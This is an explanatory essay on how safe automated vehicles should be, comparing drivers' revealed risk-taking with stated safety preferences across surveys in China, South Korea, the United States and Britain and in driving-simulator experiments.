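# Revealed human driving behavior and stated safety preferences as targets for automated vehicles

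## Revealed and stated preferences about road risk

An automated vehicle is a car, truck or bus whose software steers, accelerates and brakes for some or all of a trip. The planner, the part of the software that chooses the path and speed, has to balance safety against other things people want, such as arriving soon and riding comfortably. To find the right balance, engineers can study how people drive and treat the risks drivers take as risks they accept. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference. Engineers can also ask people how safe an automated vehicle should be, which yields a stated preference. Revealed and stated preferences about road safety can differ widely.

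*Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) found that respondents in China and South Korea wanted automated vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Suppose a driver tells an interviewer that she would ride in an automated car only if it were five times as safe, then drives home on the motorway at 108 km/h, choosing to stay one second, or 30 metres, behind the car in front. If that car brakes as hard as it can and hers can brake equally hard, she must start braking within that second to avoid hitting it. An engineer who wants to build an automated car to suit her has to know whether to go by the safety level she asks for or the following distance she chooses.

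### How a planner weighs a crash against a minute

Several times a second, a planner typically generates candidate trajectories, each a path with a speed at every point, predicts what would follow from each, and scores them. The vehicle then follows the trajectory with the best score. Engineers call the scoring formula a cost function if the planner minimizes it and a reward function if the planner maximizes it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that the two differ only by a minus sign. They write that a formula for driving may have to cover progress toward the destination, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside it. The formula has to combine all of these into a single number, because the planner can't rank a quicker but riskier trajectory against a slower,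 safer one until something sets how much added risk a given time saving justifies.

A stripped-down cost function shows where that rate sits:

cost = (weight on time × minutes) + (weight on collisions × probability of a collision)

Suppose the vehicle is waiting at a junction, and pulling out now would save one minute but add a one-in-a-million chance of a collision. The planner pulls out if its formula treats a collision as less bad than a million lost minutes, which is a little under two years, and waits if the formula treats it as worse. Any weight implies such a trade-off, and leaving collisions out of the formula gives them a weight of zero. A large enough weight keeps the car parked permanently, since every trip carries some risk.

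So somebody has to supply the weights, and people have a poor record of doing so by hand. Knox and colleagues examined how designers had arrived at the reward functions in research papers on automated driving. All eight research groups that described their process had adjusted the reward function by trial and error until the vehicle learned to drive in a way that satisfied them. Seven of the nine reward functions that could be checked gave a better score to a drive that ends in a crash halfway than to leaving the car parked. None of these reward functions came from cars on sale, but they show how easily a designer can give collisions a weight without noticing how large it is.

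The other way to get the weights is to learn them from demonstrations, or recordings of human driving. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers the weights under which the recorded driving would have been a good choice. The weight on a collision then comes from how the recorded drivers behaved at junctions and in traffic. If the woman on the motorway is among them, the weights reflect her one-second gap but not her survey answer.

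### Reading acceptable risk from accident records, or asking

The debate over which evidence should count predates automated driving. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed to infer acceptable risk from the risks society already bears. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote his two assumptions. The first is that national accident records are good enough to show consistent patterns of deaths from technology, and the second is that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to be used for prediction. Liu and colleagues add the underlying premise that society has already come close to the best balance of risk and benefit for the technologies it uses.

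Starr compared accident rates with miners' wages and with the estimated benefits of a few activities. He suggested that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly a thousand times greater than involuntary ones. Acceptable risk also seemed to grow with about the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable. People also appeared to judge other risks against the death rate from disease.

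This reasoning sets a lenient target for automated vehicles. If a new technology is acceptable whenever it is no riskier than an existing one with similar benefits, then an automated car that is only as safe as human drivers is acceptable. Liu and colleagues spell out this conclusion and then reject it.

The standard objection to inferring preferences from accident records is that they show the risks people ran, which may differ from the risks they thought they were running or would have chosen. Otway and Cohen argue more generally that people act on perceived risk, often with bad information, and for reasons that have little to do with physical danger. The objection is strong for road risk. A commuter who has no train to take is exposed to whatever crash rate the road has, and she cannot pay more to avoid drunk drivers. Starr himself had put motor vehicles on his curve for involuntary risks.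 The commuter chooses her following distance more freely than her exposure to other people's driving, but even that choice shows she accepts the risk only if she knows roughly what the risk is.

Starr also argued that as car travel spread through the population, its death rate fell to near that of disease, and he took the level it reached as a true social judgment. Otway and Cohen replied that disposable income grew about fourfold while participation in car travel grew about sevenfold, so more people may simply have become able to afford cars.

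Otway and Cohen then reran Starr's numbers. Part of a miner's wage pays for the work rather than the danger. When they subtracted two dollars an hour for the work, the cube law no longer held, and pay for risk rose roughly linearly with the risk. Starr's voluntary activities fitted a power of 1.8 better than a power of 3. His involuntary curve had four points, one of which (natural hazards) was placed arbitrarily along the benefit axis, and without it the best fit was close to a sixth power. The refitted curves cross, which leaves little support for the thousandfold gap as a general rule. Otway and Cohen did not deny that control over a risk matters to people, and Starr had hedged his own figures, but there were too few data points to produce a reliable number.

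Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues studied stated preferences in 1978. They asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to judge the risks and benefits of thirty activities and technologies, and to say how much safer or riskier each could acceptably be. The respondents thought most existing risks were too high. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013, keeping the wording as close to the original as they could. Anyone who called an activity too risky had to complete the sentence "To be acceptable, it would have to be ____ times safer".

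For motor vehicles, the typical answer was 7.9 among people who had first ranked the thirty items by risk and 4.7 among people who had first ranked them by benefit. The question was about human-driven vehicles, so the demand for a several-fold improvement is not limited to automated ones. Liu and colleagues found the same thing by another method. They showed people various death rates and asked whether each was acceptable. Half of the South Korean respondents would accept about 1 death a year per 100,000 people from human-driven cars, but the actual figure was 8.5. In China, the acceptable rate was about 0.2, and the World Health Organization's estimate of the actual rate was 18.8, about ninety times higher.

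This method makes its own assumptions: that people hold a view about acceptable risk, that a question can elicit it, and that they would stand by it if they had to give something up for more safety. The usual objection is that respondents give up nothing when they answer. Fox-Glassman and Weber told their respondents that extra safety comes at a price, and defined an acceptable level as one where more safety would not be worth that price. But the sentence respondents completed did not state a price, so nobody had to accept a slower car in exchange for a safer one.

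The same people also thought that skiing would have to be 7 to 12 times safer, but that handguns, which they rated the most dangerous item on the list, and smoking could stay about as they were. They may have thought of smoking as the smoker's own business, but the pattern does not look like a set of targets that a regulator could adopt. The gap between 7.9 and 4.7 may come from whether respondents thought about danger or benefits first, or it may be chance, since each group had only about forty people.

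Slovic offered an explanation of how someone can accept the risk of every trip and still object to the total. According to American figures from 1985 in *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, the chance of dying on any one car trip is about 1 in 4 million, a person makes some 50,000 trips in a lifetime, and about 1 person in 140 dies in a car crash. (The first two figures multiply to 1 in 80, so at least one of the three is imprecise, but the argument doesn't depend on their exact values.) A car five times as safe would reduce the risk of a trip from 1 in 4 million to 1 in 20 million, a change no driver could feel, but it would reduce the lifetime risk from 1 in 140 to 1 in 700. On this reading, the woman on the motorway responds to the risk of a single trip when she chooses a gap and to the lifetime risk when she answers the interviewer, so neither preference is exactly a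 mistake.

### Four things that "preference" can mean

Researchers and journalists often run together four things that need separate names.

| Quantity | Usual evidence | Typical unit |
|---|---|---|
| How a person drives | Recordings from cars, cameras or simulators | Seconds of gap, speed, strength of braking |
| How that person thinks they drive | Questionnaires | Self-ratings, from cautious to aggressive |
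| How that person wants to be driven | Test rides and simulator rides | Preferred gap, speed and braking; comfort ratings |
| What crash rate that person would accept from a fleet | Surveys on acceptable risk | Crashes, injuries or deaths per kilometre or per year |

A person can drive close to the car in front, believe that they keep a generous distance, and want a chauffeur to keep a longer one still. These three distances may differ, but they can be compared because each describes behavior on a trajectory and could be expressed in seconds of gap. A fleet's crash rate is an outcome added up over millions of kilometres. Comparing a gap of "one second" with a target of "five times as safe" therefore requires a model that links gaps and speeds to crashes.

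The simplest such model covers only crashes into the car ahead. It multiplies how often the leading car brakes in an emergency by the chance that the follower reacts too late for the gap. In a made-up example, a driver meets an emergency stop every 10,000 km and, at a one-second gap, reacts too late one time in fifty, so she hits the car ahead once every 500,000 km. Software that kept the same gap but reacted too late only one time in a thousand would crash once every 10 million km, one-twentieth as often. Software that kept a two-second gap but failed to detect one stopping vehicle in twenty would crash once every 200,000 km, more often than the driver does.

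A realistic model would need much more, including other kinds of crash, their severity, and the behavior of the driver behind. But this toy model shows that the two halves of the opening case are logically compatible, because a car with good enough reactions could give her both her one-second gap and her fivefold safety. It also shows why copying her gap guarantees neither a higher nor a lower crash rate.

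### Five times as safe as whom?

A safety multiple is the human crash, injury or death rate divided by the vehicle's rate. A vehicle that is k times as safe as a human driver reduces crashes by a fraction of 1 − 1/k, so twice as safe means 50 percent fewer crashes, four times 75 percent, five times 80 percent and ten times 90 percent. Multiples exaggerate differences at the upper end. Going from human parity to twice as safe removes half of all crashes, while going from four times to five removes another 5 percent of the original number. The two answers that Fox-Glassman and Weber obtained for motor vehicles, 4.7 and 7.9, correspond to 79 and 87 percent fewer deaths, which look much closer together than the multiples do.

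The average human crash rate includes drunk, distracted and inexperienced drivers, who crash far more than their share. Knox and colleagues compare American age groups by distance driven per police-reported collision, and find that drivers aged 50 to 60 cover the most distance per collision and those aged 16 and 17 the least. To estimate the risk for a teenager with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent or more, they multiply the teenage crash risk by 37, and they call the result a rough estimate.

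Even a small share of drunk driving can raise the average crash rate substantially. Suppose that drunk drivers cover one kilometre in fifty and crash at 37 times the rate of sober drivers. (The multiplier is for teenagers and is applied to all ages for simplicity; the one in fifty is only illustrative.) The average rate is then 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 37 = 1.72 times the sober rate. An automated vehicle that matched the average human would crash 72 percent more often than a sober driver, and one twice as safe as the average would crash only 14 percent less often than a sober driver.

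The woman on the motorway presumably counts herself among sober, attentive drivers. If by "human drivers" she meant the average driver, a car that met her demand would have 80 percent fewer crashes than average and be 2.9 times as safe as she is. If she meant drivers like herself, the car would need to have 88 percent fewer crashes than average, which would make it 8.6 times as safe as the average driver.

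## Surveys of how safe people want automated vehicles to be

The woman on the motorway wanted a car five times as safe as human drivers, close to the figure that Liu and colleagues reported from China and South Korea. Respondents in their main survey judged whether particular rates of death, injury and damage were acceptable, and the researchers later calculated the multiple from those judgments. American and British researchers asked the question differently, and some of their respondents seemed content with a much smaller multiple.

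### Dividing one accepted risk by another

Interviewers approached people in parks, shopping malls, bus stations and similar places and paid them to take part. Each person received a questionnaire, chosen at random, about either human-driven or self-driving vehicles. After discarding careless replies, such as those with identical answers to most questions, the researchers had 272 South Koreans in the human-driven group and 277 in the self-driving group. The Chinese groups had 239 and 260 people, respectively.

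All respondents first read statistics on road deaths and injuries at home and abroad. The self-driving group also read a description of self-driving vehicles. Respondents then rated a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". Each kind of harm had eight frequencies, ranging from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million for death, and from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million for injury and for property damage.

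For each frequency, Liu and colleagues counted the share of respondents who chose one of the two accepting answers. This share fell by about the same number of percentage points each time the risk grew tenfold, so a logarithmic curve fitted it well. The South Korean curves for deaths were:

human-driven: share accepting = −0.121 × ln(risk) − 0.891

self-driving: share accepting = −0.096 × ln(risk) − 0.752

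Here risk means deaths per person per year, and ln is the natural logarithm. Setting the share to one half and solving for the risk gives 1 death per 100,000 people for human-driven vehicles and 0.22 per 100,000 for self-driving ones. The ratio of the first risk to the second is a safety multiple of about 4.6. The Chinese curves give 4.3.

The researchers repeated the division at six levels of acceptance, from 30 to 80 percent, and averaged the results.

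| Harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

The multiple rises steadily with the share of people the vehicles have to satisfy, which the averages don't show. For deaths in South Korea, it is 3.0 at 30 percent and 8.7 at 80 percent. Some of the higher values are extrapolated beyond the data. For example, the curve implies that 80 percent of Chinese respondents would accept a death rate from self-driving vehicles of about 1 in 130 million, far below the lowest rate on the questionnaire. Without the rows outside the questionnaire's range, the averages for deaths fall to 4.8 in South Korea and about 4 in China, so the headline figure doesn't depend on those rows.

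The multiple depends on how flat the curves are. At a death rate of 1 in 100,000, the South Korean curves put acceptance at 50 percent for human-driven vehicles and 35 percent for self-driving ones. Halving the risk from self-driving vehicles raises acceptance by only about 7 points, so closing the 15-point gap takes a large cut in risk. If 5 more people in every 100 had accepted the self-driving risks, the multiple at 50 percent acceptance would have been about 2.8. A group of 277 can easily be off by 5 points by chance.

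### The risk people reject and take anyway

The multiple of four to five compares the risk people said they would accept from self-driving vehicles with the risk they said they would accept from human driving, not with the actual risk of human driving. Half the respondents would accept even human driving only at the low death rates given earlier, which were about 8 times lower than the actual rate in South Korea and 90 times lower in China. For self-driving vehicles, the corresponding rates were 38 and 376 times lower than the actual ones.

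The fitted curves imply that only about 24 percent of the South Koreans and 14 percent of the Chinese would have called their own country's road death rate acceptable, yet more than two thirds of every group held a driving licence. Respondents had just read the national figures, so ignorance of the risk cannot fully explain this. Liu and colleagues suggest that people tolerate more risk than they would call acceptable because they want the benefits of having vehicles. If so, someone who calls a risk "hard to accept" may still take it, and her answer is poor evidence of the conditions under which she would use an automated car.

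The absolute levels are also less reliable than the ratio between them. The researchers acknowledge that people find very small probabilities hard to judge. A respondent who cannot grasp the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million can still see which risks on a list are rarer, and may accept the rarer half. Counted in factors of ten, the midpoints of the lists are 1 in 100,000 for deaths and 1 in 10,000 for injuries. The South Korean halfway points for human-driven vehicles were 1 in 100,000 for deaths and 0.86 in 10,000 for injuries.

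Respondents did more than divide the listed frequencies at the midpoint. South Koreans, choosing from the same list for both outcomes, accepted property damage at a rate 3.6 times higher than injury, and the Chinese halfway point for deaths was well below the middle of the list. Still, a list with different endpoints might have produced figures other than 8 and 90. The direction of the finding is more certain, since Fox-Glassman and Weber found a similar result for human-driven vehicles without showing people a list of rates. The ratio between automated and human-driven vehicles should be less affected by the choice of list, since both groups rated the same frequencies. The ratio was also similar in China when respondents rated risks per kilometre driven.

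### A taxi with and without a driver

To find out why people accept less risk from a machine, Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students to imagine taking a taxi. Some read that the taxi driver was as safe as the average human driver, and the rest read the same about a self-driving car. The students then rated, from 1 to 10, their fear and dread (together called negative affect), their trust in the driving, and how acceptable the trip's risks were. The researchers repeated the experiment with 273 South Korean students and added a question about willingness to ride.

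Although the stated safety was identical, the self-driving taxi was rated worse than the human driver on every measure. Among the South Koreans, fear was 6.4 for the self-driving taxi and 3.5 for the human driver, trust was 5.1 and 6.2, acceptance of the risk was 4.0 and 4.6, and willingness to ride was 4.6 and 6.1. The Chinese results were similar. A statistical analysis estimated how much of the gaps in acceptance of the risk and willingness to ride could be explained by trust and how much by fear. In both countries, lower trust helped explain the lower acceptance of the risk, but fear did not. For willingness to ride, fear explained about three times as much of the gap as trust did.

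The trust result suggests that people may want automated vehicles to be several times safer than human drivers partly because they doubt safety claims. Students who trusted the self-driving taxi less had just read that it drove as safely as an average person, so some of them may not have believed it. Someone who wants a car only as safe as a human driver, but suspects that a company exaggerates its safety fourfold, will ask for a claimed improvement of four times. If such doubts explain part of the multiple, credible evidence of safety could shrink it. The experiments can't settle this, because the researchers measured trust and did not vary it.

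They also tested the multiple directly by having another 120 South Korean students read about a self-driving taxi with five times the average safety performance of human drivers. These students' acceptance of the risk was 4.61, against 4.62 in the earlier group that imagined a human driver. Trust was also about equal, and the gap in willingness to ride (5.6 against 6.0) was small enough to be chance. Fear was still higher with the self-driving taxi, at 5.4 against 3.5.

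Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that self-driving vehicles need to be four to five times as safe. Unlike the main survey, the experiment does connect the multiple to the safety of actual average drivers. But five was the only multiple they tested. The gap in risk acceptance was about half a point on a ten-point scale, and a taxi two or three times as safe might have closed it too.

### American drivers who rate themselves above average

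Most people tend to rate themselves above average, which psychologists call the better-than-average effect. A person who believes she drives much more safely than average has little reason to want a car that is only slightly safer than average. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) tested whether such beliefs explain why people demand very safe automated vehicles. They also looked for algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person or better. They ran three preregistered surveys with 4,566 Americans in all, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting data.

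The first survey had 1,745 usable responses, which the polling company YouGov supplied from a nationally representative panel. Half the respondents imagined that Uber and Lyft offered self-driving cars, and the other half imagined that these companies calculated a safety level for each human driver. Everyone then moved a slider to the lowest level of safety at which they would ride. Zero meant the accident rate of the average human driver, 50 meant half that rate, and 100 meant no accidents.

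Only 11 percent of respondents would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 percent safer than the average driver, and the share rose slowly as the cars got safer. Respondents also estimated what percentage of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66 percent, which would make the typical respondent about three times as safe as the average driver. People who rated themselves safer than a given car were much less likely to accept it, and this comparison predicted their answers better than age or sex did.

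Some of this confidence may be justified. In the earlier illustration with drunk drivers, a sober driver has 42 percent fewer crashes than the average, so most drivers can truthfully say they are safer than the mean. The slider also started at average, so below-average drivers could not rate themselves accurately. Shariff and colleagues recognized this problem and asked another 896 YouGov respondents what percentage of American drivers they were safer than. Only half of drivers can be in the safer half, however crashes are distributed, but the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 percent of drivers.

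The new scale was confusing in a different way. Before setting a required level of safety, respondents read that a car "10% safer" than the average human would change a lifetime risk of dying in a crash from 1 in 600 to 1 in 660, and that one "50% safer" would change it to 1 in 1,200. They then had to say what percentage of drivers the car would have to beat. Someone who chose 75 may have meant a car safer than 75% of drivers or a car with 75% fewer deaths. Shariff and colleagues suspect that many people in the opening survey made the opposite mistake and read a percentage of accidents as a rank.

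The two readings can imply very different levels of safety. A car with 75 percent fewer crashes than the average driver is four times as safe, but a car that is safer than 75 percent of drivers may have a much smaller advantage if most drivers are about equally safe and a reckless few raise the average crash rate. Converting a rank into a safety multiple requires knowing how crash risk varies between drivers, so the opening survey's percentages are uncertain if people read them as ranks.

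This confusion should affect answers about machines and human drivers alike, so the comparison between them is more reliable. Respondents in the opening survey were less willing to ride with a machine than with an equally safe person when the safety level was 75 or 90 percent. They were also less willing at 50 percent, but that difference could have been due to chance. When safety was given as a rank, respondents were less willing to ride with a machine at every level except the lowest. At that level, 19 people would ride in a self-driving car that ranked among the least safe drivers in the country, while only one would ride with a human driver of the same rank. Shariff and colleagues guess that a few enthusiasts would ride in a self-driving car almost regardless of how safe it was.

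The remaining survey was an experiment with 1,925 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. On average, they wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68 percent. Half of them first read an explanation of the better-than-average effect that included driving as an example. The explanation lowered the average self-rating from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. It also lowered the level of safety they required of human drivers, but there was no statistically significant drop in what they required of self-driving cars.

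So the link between self-rating and demand in the other two surveys may not be causal. People who give a high answer on one slider may tend to give a high answer on the next. Shariff and colleagues conclude that making people doubt their own driving may do little to make self-driving cars attractive. The better-than-average effect remains a plausible reason for rejecting a car that is only slightly safer than average, but the experiment does not support the idea that correcting the effect would reduce the level of safety people demand.

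### A careful and competent driver as the yardstick

British researchers have mostly compared automated vehicles with a good driver rather than an average one. They took this benchmark from the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In December 2024, the company DG Cities surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 people in the United Kingdom for a project called DeepSafe, as Suraci describes in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*. Respondents said whether they would use an automated vehicle at each of four levels of safety.

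| Safety compared with a competent and careful driver | Willing to use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

More than half would therefore use a vehicle only slightly safer than a good driver. If a good driver is 1.7 times as safe as the average driver, like the sober driver in the illustration, such a vehicle might be about twice as safe as the average. That is well below four or five times, though the comparison is rough.

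Descriptions such as "slightly safer" let respondents answer without having to judge tiny probabilities, but "much safer" could mean twice as safe to one person and a hundred times as safe to another. The jump from 3.7 to 36.8 percent is also hard to explain by crash risk, since a vehicle slightly less safe than a good driver would crash about as often as one exactly as safe. Respondents may have been reacting to whether the vehicle met a standard.

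The lowest demands come from surveys that ask whether people would support automated vehicles given a specific reduction in casualties. Suraci reports that in a second DG Cities survey, from February 2025, support for the widespread introduction of automated vehicles almost doubled if they would reduce the number of people killed or seriously injured by 10 percent, compared with no change. TransportXtra's *Public has safety concerns over advanced driver assistance systems* reports DG Cities research in which a 5 percent reduction in the number or severity of serious injuries and deaths raised support from under half to nearly three quarters. Five percent fewer casualties corresponds to a multiple of 1.05.

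But supporting a national policy is not the same as agreeing to ride in an automated vehicle, and national casualties don't directly measure a vehicle's crash rate. If automated vehicles did a tenth of all driving, and the driving they replaced was of average risk, they would have to be twice as safe as the drivers they replaced to reduce national casualties by 5 percent. The question also presented the reduction as a condition of support, so respondents didn't have to judge whether a manufacturer's promise was true. That may have removed much of the distrust that Liu and colleagues found.

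Most respondents to the DeepSafe survey also underestimated how dangerous British roads are. According to official figures, 29,711 people were killed or seriously injured on them in 2023. Of the respondents, 92 percent guessed too low, and the average guess was 11,402. Someone who believes that figure and wants casualties halved is asking for 5,701, which would be a 5.2-fold reduction from the true number.

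### What people want after talking it over

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops that gave people more time than a survey does to consider how safe automated vehicles should be, a question that may have been new to them. DG Cities and two partners held the workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk with 84 people in all, placing drivers and non-drivers in separate groups. Participants discussed road casualties, questioned an expert and worked through driving scenarios. Before the workshops, 37.9 percent thought a careful and competent driver was a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles, and 44.8 percent weren't sure. Afterwards, 72.6 percent thought it reasonable and 16.7 percent weren't sure.

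Some of this change must come from what the organizers told people. Many participants had found the phrase "careful and competent" vague, or had taken it to mean an ordinary driver. One thought half of all drivers met the standard, while others would have reserved it for the top 5 percent. Support grew after the facilitators showed a graph that placed careful and competent driving above the average. The result is therefore good evidence of how people view a benchmark they understand to be high, but weak evidence of how they view the phrase alone. Most participants rejected the average driver as a standard, and a few wanted something stricter than careful and competent.

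Participants rarely thought in crash rates. They described good driving as anticipating hazards, leaving space, choosing a suitable speed and being considerate. Researchers use multiples such as "five times as safe", but many people may have no opinion in that form until asked for one. When given a description of an incident involving an automated vehicle, participants said a careful and competent driver would have avoided it, and seldom found an excuse for it. One non-driver in Leicester argued that automated cars deserve some of the leniency shown to human drivers, because people don't ban everyone from driving after one accident.

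These reactions suggest that a low crash rate might not be enough. A vehicle could crash one fifth as often as human drivers and still offend people if its crashes were ones that any attentive person would have avoided.

Participants also did not want manufacturers to judge their own products. After the workshops, 35 people named independent certification or audits as the evidence they would trust most, and 16 named real-world safety data. This fits the idea that people ask for a high safety multiple partly because they doubt safety claims. But there were only 84 participants, and the organizers did not recruit them as a representative sample, so their answers can only illustrate the idea.

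Stewart (2026), in *Acceptance of Self-Driving Vehicles in the United States*, had Americans choose between packages of safety and reliability features, which made it harder to ask for everything. Their choices depended mainly on how often the car would ask the driver to take over and how it would warn of a system failure, not on what it would do to keep its passengers safe after a failure. These choices don't yield a safety multiple, but they suggest that people who have to choose focus on what they would notice in daily use, and that this can differ from what would matter most in an emergency.

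### How much weight the numbers can bear

Taken literally, the safety levels people want in these surveys range from 1.05 times as safe as today's roads, at which most of the British public would support automated vehicles, to 376 times as safe, at which half the Chinese respondents would call the risk acceptable. National differences may explain some of this range. Far more of it probably comes from whether respondents were asked about supporting the vehicles, riding in them or finding their risk acceptable, and from the driver or death rate used for comparison.

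The samples also limit how far the figures generalize. People interviewed in Chinese and South Korean shopping malls don't represent those countries, and the taxi experiments used students, whom Liu and colleagues expect to trust new technology more than older people do. The YouGov and DeepSafe samples are better for estimating what a whole population thinks. Random assignment makes the comparison between a machine and a human driver fair within a sample, even if the sample doesn't represent the population.

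Few of these respondents can have had much experience of riding in an automated vehicle, and experience may change their answers. Cities Today reported on British trials in which 68.3 percent of participants agreed beforehand that automated vehicles would be safer than human-driven ones, and 83.6 percent agreed afterwards. People who volunteer for such trials probably already view automated vehicles favorably, and believing that a vehicle is safe is different from asking for less safety. But if distrust inflates the safety multiple people ask for, surveys taken before they have ridden in an automated vehicle may overstate what they will insist on later.

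The best-supported finding is that people hold machines to a stricter safety standard than human drivers. Surveys found this in China, South Korea and the United States, using different scales and random assignment. They also found it when respondents read that the machine and the person were equally safe. The size of the difference is much less certain, because small changes in acceptance greatly change the estimate of how many times safer than a human driver the machine must be.

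Matching the average driver would probably satisfy few people. Very few Americans would ride in a car 10 percent safer than average, and most of the British workshop participants rejected the average as a standard. By contrast, more than a third of the DeepSafe respondents would use a vehicle that matched a careful and competent driver. There is no sign of a single safety level at which the public as a whole becomes willing to use these vehicles. Acceptance rises as vehicles get safer, so anyone who specifies how many times safer than a human driver they must be is also deciding how many people that level has to satisfy.

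The figure of four to five is not a sound target for engineers. Liu and colleagues say their model is not meant for immediate use in regulation. An even stronger reason for caution is that a rule allowing only the risks most of their respondents called acceptable would also ban human driving.

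## Experiments comparing how people drive with how they want to be driven

Several research groups have recorded how people drive, taken the same people for rides in simulated automated cars, and asked which ride they preferred. Both parts of these experiments measure gaps, speeds and braking distances, so researchers can compare them directly. Participants can also judge a ride more easily than a death rate, because they can tell within minutes whether a car follows too closely for their liking, while a rate of 1 in 100,000 is hard to picture.

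Engineers who train a planner on a user's own driving usually assume that people want to be driven the way they drive. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* by having people ride in a car that copied their own driving, without telling them whose driving it was.

### Fifteen students and four driving styles

In the first session, 15 students, most of them aged 18 to 24, drove a simulator consisting of a steering wheel, pedals and a projection screen. The 9.6-mile track included 14 driving tasks, such as merging onto an expressway and turning left on a green light. The researchers asked everyone to drive as they would on real roads.

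The students returned later to ride as passengers in simulated automated cars. The researchers had combined six of the tasks into four, and the students experienced each of these in four styles, in random order: their own recorded driving, another participant's, and two recordings the researchers had made to represent aggressive and defensive driving. Some people in a pilot had recognized their own driving by their struggles with the oversensitive steering, so the researchers smoothed the recordings and changed the scenery. After the rides, the students rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

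To compare the styles, Basu and colleagues calculated a defensiveness score from features such as the gap to the car ahead, the distance from a junction at which braking began, and the speed in a turn. They rescaled each feature across participants, so that metres, seconds and speeds could be averaged, and reversed the sign of the speeds, so that a higher number always meant more defensive driving. The score for a task was the plain average:

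defensiveness = (sum of the rescaled features) / (number of features)

Every feature counts equally, regardless of how much it affects crash risk. A student who leaves long gaps but turns fast can therefore score in the middle of the scale.

On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own. If people had no such preference, a difference this large in either direction would arise by chance about once in 80 experiments (p = .012). Nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one task, so the other six never did. The result also varied between tasks:

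| Task | Score of aggressive car | Score of defensive car | Preferred style compared with own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change lanes behind a slowing car, then merge back | −0.77 | −0.22 | More aggressive, not significant |
| Change lanes ahead of a fast car, then merge back into steady traffic | −0.89 | 1.33 | More defensive |
| Stop at a light, then turn left | −1.82 | 0.77 | More defensive |
| Turn right on green | −1.49 | 0.72 | No significant difference |

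The driving styles on offer probably explain the odd result in the first row. If the students averaged about zero on this scale, even the "defensive" car drove more aggressively than a typical student there. Students choosing at random among the four styles would then have picked driving that was, on average, about 0.25 more aggressive than their own. The left-turn result is more convincing because the students chose more defensive driving than their own, even though random choice would have pushed the result toward aggression by about the same amount.

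The p-value overstates the strength of the overall evidence. It comes from about 60 comparisons because the researchers counted each student once per task, and more than once if several styles tied for first. Someone who likes gentle driving at a junction probably likes it on the expressway too, so four answers from one student provide less information than one answer from each of four students. The students also had only four styles to choose from, so the results don't show what they would have chosen from the full range.

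### The style people think is theirs

On each task, 80 to 93 percent of the students preferred the style they thought was closest to their own driving, but 46 to 67 percent failed to identify their own driving. The defensiveness scores of the preferred style and the perceived own style had a correlation of .86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between the scores of the perceived and actual own styles was only .40. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car that drives the way they think they drive.

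The students were somewhat better at recognizing their own style than if they had guessed, since random picks among the four styles would be wrong 75 percent of the time. One student who rode with a recording of their own driving complained that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

Another possible explanation for the correlation of .86 is that the students rated preference and similarity in the same interview, and those who had just enjoyed a ride may have been inclined to call it typical of their own driving. That would fit with American drivers' tendency to rate themselves as safer than most. Either way, a recording of someone's driving is a poor guide to the ride she would choose, and what she says about her own driving may be a better one. Basu turned instead to learning from passengers' choices between trajectories in *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich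 Human Guidance*.

### Other simulators and a questionnaire

Speed is harder to feel in a simulator that doesn't move, and people tend to drive too fast. The students may therefore have driven more aggressively than they do in everyday life, which would exaggerate the difference between how they drive and how they like to be driven. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, used a real car cabin on a moving platform. Of their 42 German participants, ten had to stop because of motion sickness.

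The remaining 32 steered along a five-kilometre rural road with more than 30 bends and four oncoming trucks, while software controlled the speed. They then rode the same road in clear weather and in rain, with a replay of their own driving and with three programmed styles. The sporty style cut corners and allowed strong acceleration, and another kept to the centre of the lane. The passive style cut corners only a little, accelerated gently and moved about 20 centimetres away from oncoming trucks. The researchers had taken the settings for these styles from recordings of people driving on real rural roads, so the passive style was within the range of human driving.

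| Style | Satisfaction (out of 10) | Ride comfort (out of 10) | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.3 | 8.4 | 4.0 |
| Centre of the lane | 7.9 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| Replay of own driving | 7.0 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| Sporty | 5.7 | 5.8 | 3.0 |

Participants rated the passive style significantly higher than a replay of their own driving on all three measures. But a replay reproduces clumsy steering as well as safety margins, and half the participants had never driven a simulator before. They also considered the lane-centre style, which made no allowance for oncoming trucks, more reliable than the replay. Some of the apparent preference for caution may therefore be a preference for precise steering.

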